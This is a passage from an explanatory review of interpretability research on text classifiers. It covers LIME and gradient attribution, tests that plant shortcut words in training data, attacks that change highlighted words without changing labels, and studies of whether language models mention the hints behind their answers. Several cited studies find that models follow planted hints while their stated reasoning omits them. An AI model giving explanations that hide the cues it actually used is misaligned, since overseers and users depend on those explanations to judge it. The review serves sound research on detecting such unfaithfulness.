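The evidence on models from 2025 and 2026 is less direct. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how closely the internal representations of different models match. The match was 0.47 when both models received the same sentences, 0.44 when one received paraphrases and 0.22 when one received scrambled versions. Scrambling made little difference in the first layer and more in later layers. The representations evidently depend on word order, but a change in a model's representation doesn't guarantee a change in its answer.

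Models can still extract a great deal from scrambled text. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the words of written reasoning about problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Models that received the shuffled reasoning gave the correct answer 62% to 90% of the time, compared with at most 3% when random words replaced the original ones. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the problem still has a correct answer and finding it in a jumbled solution is a useful skill.

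Logical rewording remains a problem for some recent models. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent across all versions of a question only 86.6% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini was just as accurate on the originals, but its consistency was 60.3%, or 85.4% when it reasoned before answering. The older reasoning model o4-mini reached 96.9% consistency. Most models did best when the question was switched to the passive voice, which suggests that logical changes were harder for them than surface ones. These scores measure consistency in general, so they don't give a rate of over-stability.

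*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a method closer to contrast sets, in which a language model rewrites multiple-choice questions so that a different option becomes correct. Gardner and colleagues had thought such edits very hard to automate, because the software would usually need to be able to do the task already.

People may still be better at recovering word order itself. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested models on fixed expressions with their characters scrambled. The models often explained an expression's meaning correctly but failed to reconstruct it, whereas people can often put such an expression back in order.

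## Do highlighted words show which correlation a classifier used?

An edit can show that a classifier depends on a particular word, but someone has to suspect the word first. Feature attribution doesn't require this, because it scores the words in a text and highlights them accordingly. A developer who sees a director's name highlighted knows that something is wrong. This works only if the scores are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the classifier made its prediction, and the common methods calculate them in quite different ways.

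### How LIME and gradients score words

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME two years before their work on paraphrase rules. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs. It explains a label in four steps:

1. Make many shortened versions of the text by deleting random selections of words.
2. Run the classifier on each version and record the probability it gives to the label.
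3. Fit a simple model, with one weight per word, that predicts these probabilities from the words that remain.
4. Highlight the words with the largest weights.

If $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for a shortened version $z$, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros for the words present and absent, the weights $w$ minimise

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-w\cdot z'\big)^{2}.$$

The factor $\pi(z)$ gives more influence to versions closer to the original. A cap on the number of words with non-zero weights keeps the explanation short.

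For "a Seagal failure", the invented bag-of-words classifier gives "negative" a probability of 86% with both words present, 73% with only "Seagal", 69% with only "failure" and 50% with neither. LIME's simple model needs a constant because the probability is 50% with no words left. If it has one and all four versions count equally, "Seagal" gets a weight of 0.20 and "failure" a weight of 0.16, which is the right order. Deleting "Seagal" doesn't change the label, but LIME still detects the word's effect because it uses probabilities.

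LIME recovered more than 90% of the words used by classifiers simple enough to inspect directly, which used at most ten words per text. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME can fail when a classifier's behaviour is far from additive even for small changes to the text. For example, one weight per word can't fully describe a classifier in which the effect of "failure" depends on whether "not" is also present.

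Gradient methods need access to the inside of a neural network, which represents each word as a list of numbers. For each number, the gradient measures how fast the classifier's output would change if that number changed slightly. Each word therefore has a list of gradients, which a developer has to reduce to one score. Some developers take the square root of the sum of the squared gradients, and some take the average. Others multiply each gradient by the corresponding number in the word's list and add up the results, which is called gradient times input.

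A gradient can be close to zero when the classifier is already certain, even if the word was decisive. *Integrated gradients* deals with this by averaging the gradient at $m$ points between a blank input $b$ and the real input $x$. The score for word $i$ is

$$(x_i-b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_i} f\Big(b+\frac{k}{m}(x-b)\Big).$$

LIME measures how the classifier's output changes when a word is removed, while a plain gradient measures how it would respond to a tiny change in the word, usually one that doesn't produce any actual word. The methods can disagree completely. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four of them to the same BERT classifier and film-review sentence. Gradient length scored "eastwood" highest of all the words in the sentence, LIME and gradient times input scored it lowest, and integrated gradients scored it in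 the middle. A developer checking whether BERT relied on famous names could therefore get either answer, depending on the method.

### Wolves, huskies and message headers

LIME's best-known success involves photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 other pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

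They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The classifier was right about eight pictures but misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations, which highlighted patches of each image instead of words.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
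| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

That is a large improvement, but the conditions were favourable. Snow is easy to recognise, and the ten pictures included both kinds of mistake that the cue would cause. Nearly half of the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation. Everyone saw the explanations on a second look, so some of the others might have noticed the snow then even without them.

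The same researchers also give a text example in which nobody planted the cue, so it is closer to what a developer would face. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was 94% accurate on held-out messages. LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

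On a separate collection of religious and atheist web pages, the classifier scored 57.3%. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored 88.6% on the newsgroups and 69.0% on the web pages, so a developer who compared only newsgroup accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. Crowd workers who saw explanations from both were good at picking the better one. In another experiment, workers with no training in machine learning marked the highlighted words they considered irrelevant. Three rounds of this took about 11 minutes in total and produced a classifier that did much better on the web pages.

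These workers didn't need to know the cue in advance, because "Posting" looks irrelevant to someone's religion. But the experiment doesn't establish how often LIME misses a cue. To measure that, researchers need a classifier for which they already know which cues it uses.

### Planting a word and looking for it in the highlights

Bastings and colleagues created such classifiers by planting shortcuts in three real datasets: short film-review sentences (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Their test works as follows:

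1. Invent special words that occur nowhere in the data, and a rule that connects them to the labels.
2. Copy some of the real examples, insert the special words, set the labels according to the rule and add the copies to the training data, making it 20% larger.
3. Train a classifier on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on texts that all contain the special words. The first classifier should be almost perfect and the second should do no better than guessing.
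5. Run each attribution method on the first classifier and check whether the special words come out on top.

The fourth step shows that the classifier uses the shortcut. In every case, classifiers trained on the enlarged data scored at least 99.7%, while those trained on the original data scored 50%.

The researchers used three rules. Under the simplest, a single word determines the label. Under the second, that word counts only if another special word is also present. Under the third, two special words are present and their order determines the label. The two-word rules imitate a shortcut that other researchers had found in BERT. If a film review contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", where the "3" means nothing on its own, BERT largely ignored the rest of the text.

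The table shows results for full film reviews. Each figure is the share of top-ranked words that were planted. This counts the top word for the one-word rule and the top two words for the other rules. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that processes text word by word.

| Method | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: word order | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: word order |
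|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 99% | 87% | 96% | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Gradient times input | 59% | 35% | 50% | 100% | 35% | 81% |
| Integrated gradients | 99% | 62% | 61% | 100% | 71% | 79% |
| LIME | 99% | 77% | 71% | 100% | 66% | 80% |

Gradient length was clearly the best method for BERT and among the worst for the LSTM on the two-word rules. A method with a perfect score on the one-word rule could still do poorly when the word counted only in context, as gradient times input did on the LSTM, where it fell from 100% to 35%. With a two-word rule, a score near 50% can mean that the method reliably finds one of the words and misses the other. In the toxic comments, a developer using gradient length on the LSTM would have needed to read to the 13th word in the ranking, on average, to find both words of an ordered pair.

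Small technical choices mattered as much as the method. On BERT, averaging the gradients instead of taking their length reduced the score for the one-word rule from 99% to about 40% on the full reviews, probably because positive and negative values cancel out. LIME found the planted word in 67% of the toxic comments when it used 100 shortened versions of each text, and in all of the comments when it used 3,000. The score for the one-word rule ranged from 16% to 99% for integrated gradients on BERT, depending on the dataset and settings such as the "blank" input. People who look at the highlighting usually can't tell which settings produced it.

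Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient length for finding simple word shortcuts in BERT. Gradient length shows that a word matters, but not which label it supports. The planted rules were also easier to score than most natural shortcuts would be. A special word that fully determines the label belongs at the top of the ranking, but a classifier weighs "Spielberg" alongside real evidence, so the name's correct rank may be third or tenth. Each result comes from a single training run, and both kinds of network are now old.

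### When nobody knows what to look for

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people detect a spurious correlation when they have no particular cue in mind. They used only images (X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs). They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as the cue. For each cue, they compared a model that relied on it with a normal model that didn't.

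When the tag was in the picture, the gradient methods tended to highlight it even if the model ignored it. The researchers measured how closely each explanation resembled one that marks only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. On the dog photographs, integrated gradients scored 0.79 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.77 for the normal model. Plain gradients scored 0.71 and 0.76, so they highlighted the tag slightly more for the model that wasn't using it. The methods separated the two models better on hand X-rays, where integrated gradients scored 0.67 and 0.46. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

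The researchers also compared the two models' explanations on pictures without the cue, which might be all that a developer has. They conclude that the methods fail here, although for the tag, the two models' explanations were only weakly similar by their own scale (0.32 to 0.42) under three of the four methods. The conclusion can still be right, because noticing that difference requires both models, and a developer usually has only one and doesn't know what a normal explanation would look like.

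The same difficulty would arise with text, because highlighting can't mark an actor's name in a review that doesn't mention the actor. In the experiment with planted actor names, GPT-2 learned a strong shortcut from names in 0.3% of the training extracts. If the names were equally rare in the reviews a developer inspected, a random sample of 100 would have about a three-in-four chance of containing no planted names.

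Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median rating for the classifier that relied on a cue was 4. With highlighting, it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible cues. The median fell to 2 only in the group that had received the warning and used a method that tests for a concept named in advance.

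People who had no warning and saw highlighting gave the normal classifier a median rating of 4 and the faulty one a 3. The researchers interpreted this as a failure, because a 3 is not a rejection. The highlighting may still have made these people somewhat more suspicious of the faulty one, but the effect was much weaker than in the husky experiment.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They also used images, this time of simple computer-generated shapes. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a separate classifier to predict from one explanation which kind of model it came from, and tested it on explanations from models that weren't used in its training.

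Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and at least 98% on the other. On the second dataset, it was this accurate even for pictures that lacked the cue and belonged to an unrelated class, where Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of the problem.

This is consistent with the finding about people. The classifier was trained on explanations of 140 models, each labelled as relying or not relying on the cue it had to detect. A developer who has only one model and doesn't know the cue has no such labelled examples. The reply shows that an explanation can contain traces of a shortcut, but a developer would still need a way to recognise them.

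### Changing the highlights without changing the label

Two attacks on text explanations search for small edits that change which words the software highlights without changing the classifier's label. Adversarial attacks usually try to change the label.

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, replaced words with the near-synonyms that changed the word scores most. They tested six kinds of neural network on five datasets. In one example, a news item about Romania's offer of a military base stayed in the category "World", and the probability fell only from 99% to 97%, but the new word scores were essentially unrelated to the old ones (correlation −0.07).

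Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) tested integrated gradients on a RoBERTa classifier with 872 film-review sentences in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*. They counted an attack as successful if it substantially changed the word scores but not the label.

| Type of edit | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Misspelling the most highlighted word | 86.0% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 67.1% |
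| Changing word forms, such as the tense | 39.5% |
| Deleting the least highlighted words | 32.1% |

Ivankay and colleagues conclude that such explanations are not faithful. They assume, following Jacovi and Goldberg, that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations. But the classifier may have reached the same label by using different words, in which case a faithful explanation has to change.

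The invented classifier shows that this can happen. Its true word contributions are known exactly, so the explanation contains no error. If "Seagal" is misspelled in "a Seagal failure", the classifier no longer recognises the name. The label is still negative, because "failure" alone is enough, but the contributions change from −1.0 and −0.8 to 0 and −0.8. The cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.62, close to the limit of 0.6 that Atmakuri and colleagues used to judge their misspelling attack. Their highest figure, 86%, comes from this kind of edit. When they changed "astounding" to "astoumding", a classifier that had relied on that word would have had to rely on others.

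Some of the edits also changed the meaning. In the Romanian example, the attack replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", a different politician. The most frequent replacements in the film reviews included "cinematographic" for "movie" and "wicked" for "bad". It is reasonable for a classifier to treat those words differently.

We can't tell from the attacks which reading is right, because neither study had an independent record of what the classifier used. For integrated gradients, the planted-word tests are separate evidence that the scores can be badly wrong, so some of the changes in highlighting probably reflect faulty explanations. To check a particular pair of sentences, a developer could replace the highlighted word in each and measure how much the classifier's probability changes. If the word matters only in the sentence where the software highlighted it, the change in highlighting was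 right.

### Reasons that people expect

Highlighting would matter less if people could already tell why a model made a mistake. In *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?*, Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) compared people's explanations with word scores for NLI models. The explanations came from annotators who wrote examples to fool a model. Whenever they succeeded, they explained why the correct label was correct and why they thought the model had got it wrong.

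In a study by Prasad and colleagues, three of the researchers marked the words that each annotator seemed to consider important in 60 examples. The team then correlated these marks with integrated gradients and subtracted the correlation they found when they used explanations of unrelated examples. The result was 0.39 for the smaller version of BERT and between 0.20 and 0.33 for five other language models. The larger version of each model matched people's explanations less well than the smaller one. A better match was not associated with higher accuracy on HANS, the test for reliance on word overlap.

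The annotators' accounts matched the scores only weakly, but the annotators may not be to blame. They mixed reasons for the correct label with guesses about the model, and they were writing about the model they had fooled, not the ones in the comparison. The researchers also treated integrated gradients as the models' actual behaviour, although the method often failed to find even a single planted word in BERT. The weak correlation could mean that people misjudge models, that the scores misrepresent them, or both.

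A more recent approach automates the judgement of whether highlighted words look reasonable. *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) defines a prediction as trustworthy if it is correct and the reasoning behind it is plausible. The paper's software, TOKI, checks whether the words LIME ranks as most important are related in meaning to the predicted label. Measured against people's judgements of about 8,000 predictions, TOKI was far more accurate than a check based on the classifier's confidence.

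The researchers distinguish trustworthiness from robustness, which is whether a prediction survives small edits. In their main example, a BERT classifier correctly labelled an Amazon book review as negative. It kept that label under an automatic attack and again when they replaced ten highlighted words by hand, so it would have passed a test of robustness. But LIME's top words included "back", "the", "anything" and "through", which don't indicate whether a book is good. Removing some of these words changed the label to positive, and inserting "back", "through" and "anything" into a favourable review changed its label to negative.

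Conversely, a classifier can label a review correctly because of the word "dull" and then fail when someone writes "tedious" instead.

The Amazon example is good evidence for LIME because the researchers confirmed its suggestion by editing the text. TOKI's automatic check is weaker because it tests only whether the words LIME highlights are plausible. A prediction passes if LIME highlights sensible words but omits the cue the classifier used. A word related in meaning to a label also isn't always a reason to apply that label. For example, a term for a religious group may be closely related to "hate speech" without being grounds for calling a comment hateful.

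### From the human-model gap to distrust of explanations

People and classifiers respond differently to small changes in wording, which is evidence that classifiers sometimes rely on cues a reader would reject. Explanations of their output can still be accurate in those cases. If a classifier labels "a Seagal failure" negative mainly because of the name, an explanation that highlights "Seagal" is accurate, and it is useful because it shows that the classifier had a bad reason for the label.

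What a user concludes depends on both the real cause and the displayed one.

| Classifier relied mainly on | Highlighted word | Likely reaction of the user |
|---|---|---|
| "failure" | "failure" | justified trust |
| "Seagal" | "Seagal" | justified suspicion |
| "failure" | "Seagal" | false alarm |
| "Seagal" | "failure" | misplaced trust |

The last row is the case Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. The planted-word tests give an idea of how often a method misses the real cue, but not of how often it highlights something reassuring instead. A user will be puzzled to see "the" highlighted but will probably stop looking after seeing "dull", and film reviews contain many words like "dull".

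The gap still matters because it affects how likely the last row is. Suppose a method detects 70% of the unreasonable cues a classifier uses, highlights sensible words whenever it misses one, and never raises a false alarm. If the classifier relies on such a cue in 10% of its predictions, about 3% of the sensible-looking explanations come from predictions that rely on one. If it does so in half of its predictions, the figure is 23%. With a perfectly faithful method, both figures would be zero. Evidence that a classifier often relies on bad cues is therefore a reason to demand a more accurate explanation method, and to trust sensible highlights less until one is available.

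The evidence for the gap between people and classifiers also overstates how often classifiers rely on spurious words. Some answers change because the classifier was close to undecided, or because the edit removed information. In those cases, there may be no spurious word for highlighting to identify.

An explanation can also correctly identify every word a model used and still mislead. An NLI model that follows the word-overlap rule will correctly predict that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". It uses the words "doctor", "actor" and "paid", which a reader would also choose. Highlighting them is accurate but hides that the prediction didn't depend on who paid whom. Bastings and colleagues limited their tests to word shortcuts partly because people would struggle to recognise a rule about overlap or grammar from a set of highlights. BERT exploited several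 patterns of this kind in the UNMASK audit, including the relative length of the two sentences.

It is equally hard to see which words a classifier has ignored. In the input-reduction example, the system gave the same answer without "Broncos", the word that made the question answerable. A low score for that word would have been faithful, but a user would have had to notice that it wasn't highlighted.

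Edits can catch some of these failures. UNMASK tests a suspected pattern by removing it from the text, without using attribution. Developers can also use edits to check the highlighting. If replacing "Seagal" with "Spielberg" reverses the label but the explanation barely highlights the name, the explanation has left out something the classifier used.

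## Do language models report the cues behind their own classifications?

A language model's explanation of its own classification could describe cues that highlighted words can't show, such as a rule about word overlap. But the model writes the explanation the way it writes any text, by predicting what comes next, and a sensible reason is a likely continuation whether or not it influenced the label.

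### Comparing influence with mention

The basic test needs no access to the inside of the model:

1. Ask the model for a label and an explanation.
2. Change one feature of the text, for example by inserting a word, and ask again.
3. Note whether the label changed. If it did, the feature had influence.
4. Check whether the explanation for the version with the feature mentions it.

A faithful explanation should mention the feature if it had influence and leave it out otherwise. Here are invented results for 100 edits.

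| | Explanation mentions the feature | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Label changed | 30 | 20 |
| Label stayed the same | 10 | 40 |

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, summarise such results with a measure called Phi-CCT, which is the correlation between influence and mention. If $a$ and $b$ are the numbers in the first row and $c$ and $d$ those in the second, then

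$$\phi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}=\frac{30\cdot 40-20\cdot 10}{\sqrt{50\cdot 50\cdot 40\cdot 60}}\approx 0.41.$$

A score of 1 would mean that the explanations mention exactly the features that had influence, and 0 that mention and influence are unrelated.

Some tests use only the first row, where these explanations mention the feature 60% of the time. An explanation that listed every word in the text would score 100% on such a test without showing which words had influence. The correlation also depends on what share of the edits have influence, which makes scores from differently built datasets hard to compare. If the explanations still mentioned 60% of influential features and 20% of the others, but only 5% of the edits changed the label, the correlation would fall to 0.21.

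Both halves of the test are also crude. Deleting "Seagal" from "a Seagal failure" doesn't change the invented classifier's label, so an explanation that accurately cited the name would count as wrong. An older version of the measure, CCT, uses graded changes in the model's probabilities rather than label changes. An explanation can also mention a name in passing while giving a different reason for the label.

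### Hints that the explanations left out

The best-known early result is from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both long obsolete, write out their reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions that included a cue towards a particular answer. In one version, the correct answer to every solved example in the prompt was "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. Cues towards wrong answers lowered accuracy on a set of 13 reasoning tasks by as much as 36 percentage points, but only one of the 426 explanations reviewed mentioned the cue.

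Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both rates are much higher than the one in 426 from the earlier test, though the designs differ and these two models are now old as well.

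Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that newer models follow such hints less often, which leaves fewer switched answers to examine. This is a good reason to want another test, but it doesn't show that newer models disclose the hints they still follow. A model could follow hints less often without becoming more likely to mention them when it does.

### Predicting a model's other answers

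Mayne and colleagues instead test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Researchers call this *counterfactual simulatability*. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. The observer, another language model, reads about a second patient who differs in one or two respects and predicts the first model's answer, once without the explanation and once with it.

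If $A_0$ is the observer's accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ its accuracy with them, the *normalized simulatability gain* is

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

This is the net share of the observer's mistakes that the explanations remove. A negative value means that they make the predictions worse.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Six datasets contain records about patients, employees, bank customers or people's incomes, and the seventh contains dilemmas for self-driving cars. The table shows averages over five observers. The last column gives the share of cases in which all five were wrong even with the explanation.

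| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations from all 18 models helped observers predict the models' answers, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. Explanations from very small models helped least, but there was no clear trend with size among the large commercial models. Some mistakes were unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. Even an observer who knew Qwen 3 32B's most common answer to every question would have reached a gain of only 77.8%. The gain from its explanations was 35.6%, so inconsistency explains less than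 half of the shortfall.

Part of the gain may have little to do with the explanations' faithfulness. Without explanations, the observers expected the model to change its answer too often. When its answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a different one 17% to 39% of the time, and explanations reduced this to 12% to 20%. Almost any coherent argument for the first answer might have prevented some of these errors.

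Mayne and colleagues tested this possibility by replacing each explanation with one from another company's model that had given the same answer. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. Across the five model families, a model's own explanations added 1.7 to 4.3 points more than borrowed ones. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. That seems reasonable because the advantage was consistent, but borrowed explanations still delivered roughly nine tenths of the gain. Observers could therefore have learned most of this from another model's explanations, presumably because different models tend to weigh the same obvious factors. Any benefit from revealing a shortcut peculiar to one model would have to be in the remaining tenth.

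### Two explanations with something missing

In one case from the income data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000 a year in 1994. Its explanation gave her occupation as the dominant factor and discussed her age, working hours, degree and the pay gap between men and women, but didn't mention race or marital status. When the description changed to a black, divorced woman with the same job, age, hours and education, the model predicted that she earned less. All five observers had expected the prediction to stay the same.

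Both changes happened at once, so the example can't show which one mattered. The model also answered each version only once, so we can't tell whether it was close to undecided. Across the income data, a change in education made explanations 1.6 times as likely to mislead all five observers, while a change in race made this no more likely. Mayne and colleagues conclude that explanations are unfaithful mostly because models have difficulty explaining the relevant factors, not because they are trying to obscure social bias.

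But that comparison could easily miss a rare effect. Suppose that, in general, 7% of explanations mislead all the observers, and that changing the race reverses the answer in one further case in 200, where the explanation never mentions race. The rate would rise from 7% to 7.5%, a ratio of 1.07, which is hard to tell from no effect.

A case from the driving dilemmas is clearer because only gender changed. The car could continue ahead, killing the four men inside, or swerve, killing four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue, and both explanations cited a preference for not actively steering into people. With the genders swapped, both models chose to swerve. They spared the women each time, and the stated principle can't account for both answers.

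### People gained more confidence than accuracy

All the observers in that study were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested 28 people as well. They saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each condition, that is only 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may have come from considering the questions a second time, but such a large rise in confidence with almost no gain in accuracy should concern anyone who relies on explanations to decide how much to trust a model.

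The participants' comments suggest why the explanations helped so little. The explanations were useful when they included a criterion that also applied to the second question, but often they concerned something else or drew attention to a detail that turned out not to matter. One participant noticed that the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this comment to illustrate how a persuasive explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

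Language models in the same role gained much more, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. These figures aren't directly comparable with the human ones because the models could decline to guess. This seems to have counted as a mistake, since the weaker model scored only 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions before it saw any explanations. Some of the models' improvement may have come from guessing more often. GPT-4 is also an old model, and nobody has shown that people would gain as little from the explanations that Mayne and colleagues studied. But we also can't assume that Mayne and colleagues' results hold for human readers.

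### Asking a model to reverse its own label

A self-explanation can also be an edit. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and NLI examples. Each model labelled a text, edited it as little as possible to change that label, and then labelled the edited text. The researchers counted the edit as faithful if the label changed.

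Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Larger models also more often edited words that people had marked as evidence for the correct label. In one variant of the prompt, the model had to name the words behind its label and then change them. This made the edits smaller. It also brought them closer to the human evidence, which made the explanations more plausible, but the edits reversed the label less often, which made the explanations less faithful.

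Neither the faithfulness score nor the human-alignment score is designed to expose shortcuts. Suppose a model relies on both "Seagal" and "failure" when it labels "a Seagal failure" negative. If it changes "failure" to "triumph" and the label reverses, the edit counts as faithful and matches the human evidence, but the user does not learn that the model also relies on the name. If it instead changes "Seagal" to "Spielberg" and the label reverses, the user can see the shortcut, but the edit scores lower on human alignment because no reader would have marked the name as evidence. Successful edits that score badly on human alignment should therefore be the most useful to a developer looking for shortcuts.

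### Training models to mention what influenced them

Cheah and colleagues tried to improve explanations by rewarding a model whenever it mentioned an edit that had influenced its answer or left out one that hadn't. They used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B. Each edit either inserted a random word into the question or added a suggestion of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They chose the examples so that half of the edits influenced the model's answer.

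The table gives Phi-CCT before and after training on the same kind of edit. The first pair of scores comes from new questions in the datasets used for training, and the second pair from two other datasets.

| Model and type of edit | Familiar datasets | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, random word | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Qwen, random word | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Llama, suggested answer | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
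| Qwen, suggested answer | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

Training worked well on familiar datasets. On other datasets, it worked when the cue was a suggested answer, especially with Qwen, but scores stayed close to zero when the cue was a random word. This may be because the models mostly learned to recognise a type of cue, and the suggestions follow a few fixed templates while the random words don't.

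Training on one type of cue hardly carried over to the other. The only clear gain was Llama's, from 0.05 to 0.18 on random words after training on suggestions. (Cheah and colleagues' text describes this as transfer from random words to suggestions, but their results table gives only 0.06 for that.) This is a serious limitation for spurious correlations, because developers can train a model to mention a cue they already know it follows, but disclosure is most needed for shortcuts nobody has thought of.

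Poor explanations can also earn the full reward. In one example, a model had to choose what Remy, who was in a hurry to give directions, would want to do next. Inserting the word "tutorially" into one of the options made the model switch to a different one, that Remy "needed to make sure the directions were accurate". After training, its explanation was that Remy would go on "without worrying about making sure they are accurate" or organised in a "tutorially" fashion. This explanation received the full reward because it contains the inserted word, even though it contradicts the chosen answer and doesn't identify the word as a reason for it.

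The size of the gains is also uncertain. During training, the researchers judged influence from the original model's answers, and they didn't measure how far the trained model's answers had moved. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the answers changing to fit the explanations. They also didn't report whether the models became less accurate at the tasks themselves.

When they trained Qwen only to answer yes or no to whether an inserted word had changed its label, its answers reached a correlation of 0.55 with the truth. But models trained this way still left influential words out of their explanations. A model may therefore be able to detect a cue's effect even when its explanation doesn't mention the cue. Asking about a specific feature may be more informative than asking for reasons in general.

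### Whether the tests suit self-explanations

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for self-explanations for three reasons. A language model can answer the same question differently at different times. It can react to trivial changes, such as a missing comma, so an edit may change the label even if the content of the edit did not matter. And it can answer from general knowledge when the relevant part of the text has been removed, or respond strangely because the edited text looks unnatural.

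Researchers can measure the first problem by repeating questions. Mayne and colleagues did this, and the explanations still performed well below the limit set by the consistency of the answers. The third problem is less serious for their test than for tests that delete or insert words, because they took most of their cases from real records. Herrewijnen and colleagues also concede that if removing the words cited in an explanation doesn't change the label, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

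The strongest objection is that the label changes may be trivial. If inserting almost any adverb would have changed the label, leaving "tutorially" out of the explanation doesn't conceal a reason. A fair test would compare each edit with several neutral ones and count the feature as influential only if its edit changed the label more often than the neutral edits did. The triage studies lacked this comparison too. For Qwen 3 32B, the average gain stayed between 26% and 30% across three phrasings of the instructions, but that doesn't show that any single changed answer was meaningful.

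They also argue that language models have no access to the process that produces their answers. The small but consistent advantage of a model's own explanations over borrowed ones is evidence against the strongest form of this claim. This evidence comes from simulatability tests, which they set aside in a footnote on the grounds that simulatability depends on both faithfulness and plausibility.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by whether they help people make decisions. This is sensible for uses such as listing the arguments for and against a diagnosis, where a doctor can check each argument and it doesn't matter how the model came up with it. It doesn't help someone who needs to know why a model rejected an application. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so self-explanations still need to be tested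 for faithfulness.

### Helpful on average, silent about the cue

The favourable and unfavourable results are mostly compatible because they cover different cases. Simulatability is an average over every case, including the many in which a model relied on ordinary reasons, while the tests with hints included only cases in which a cue had changed the answer.

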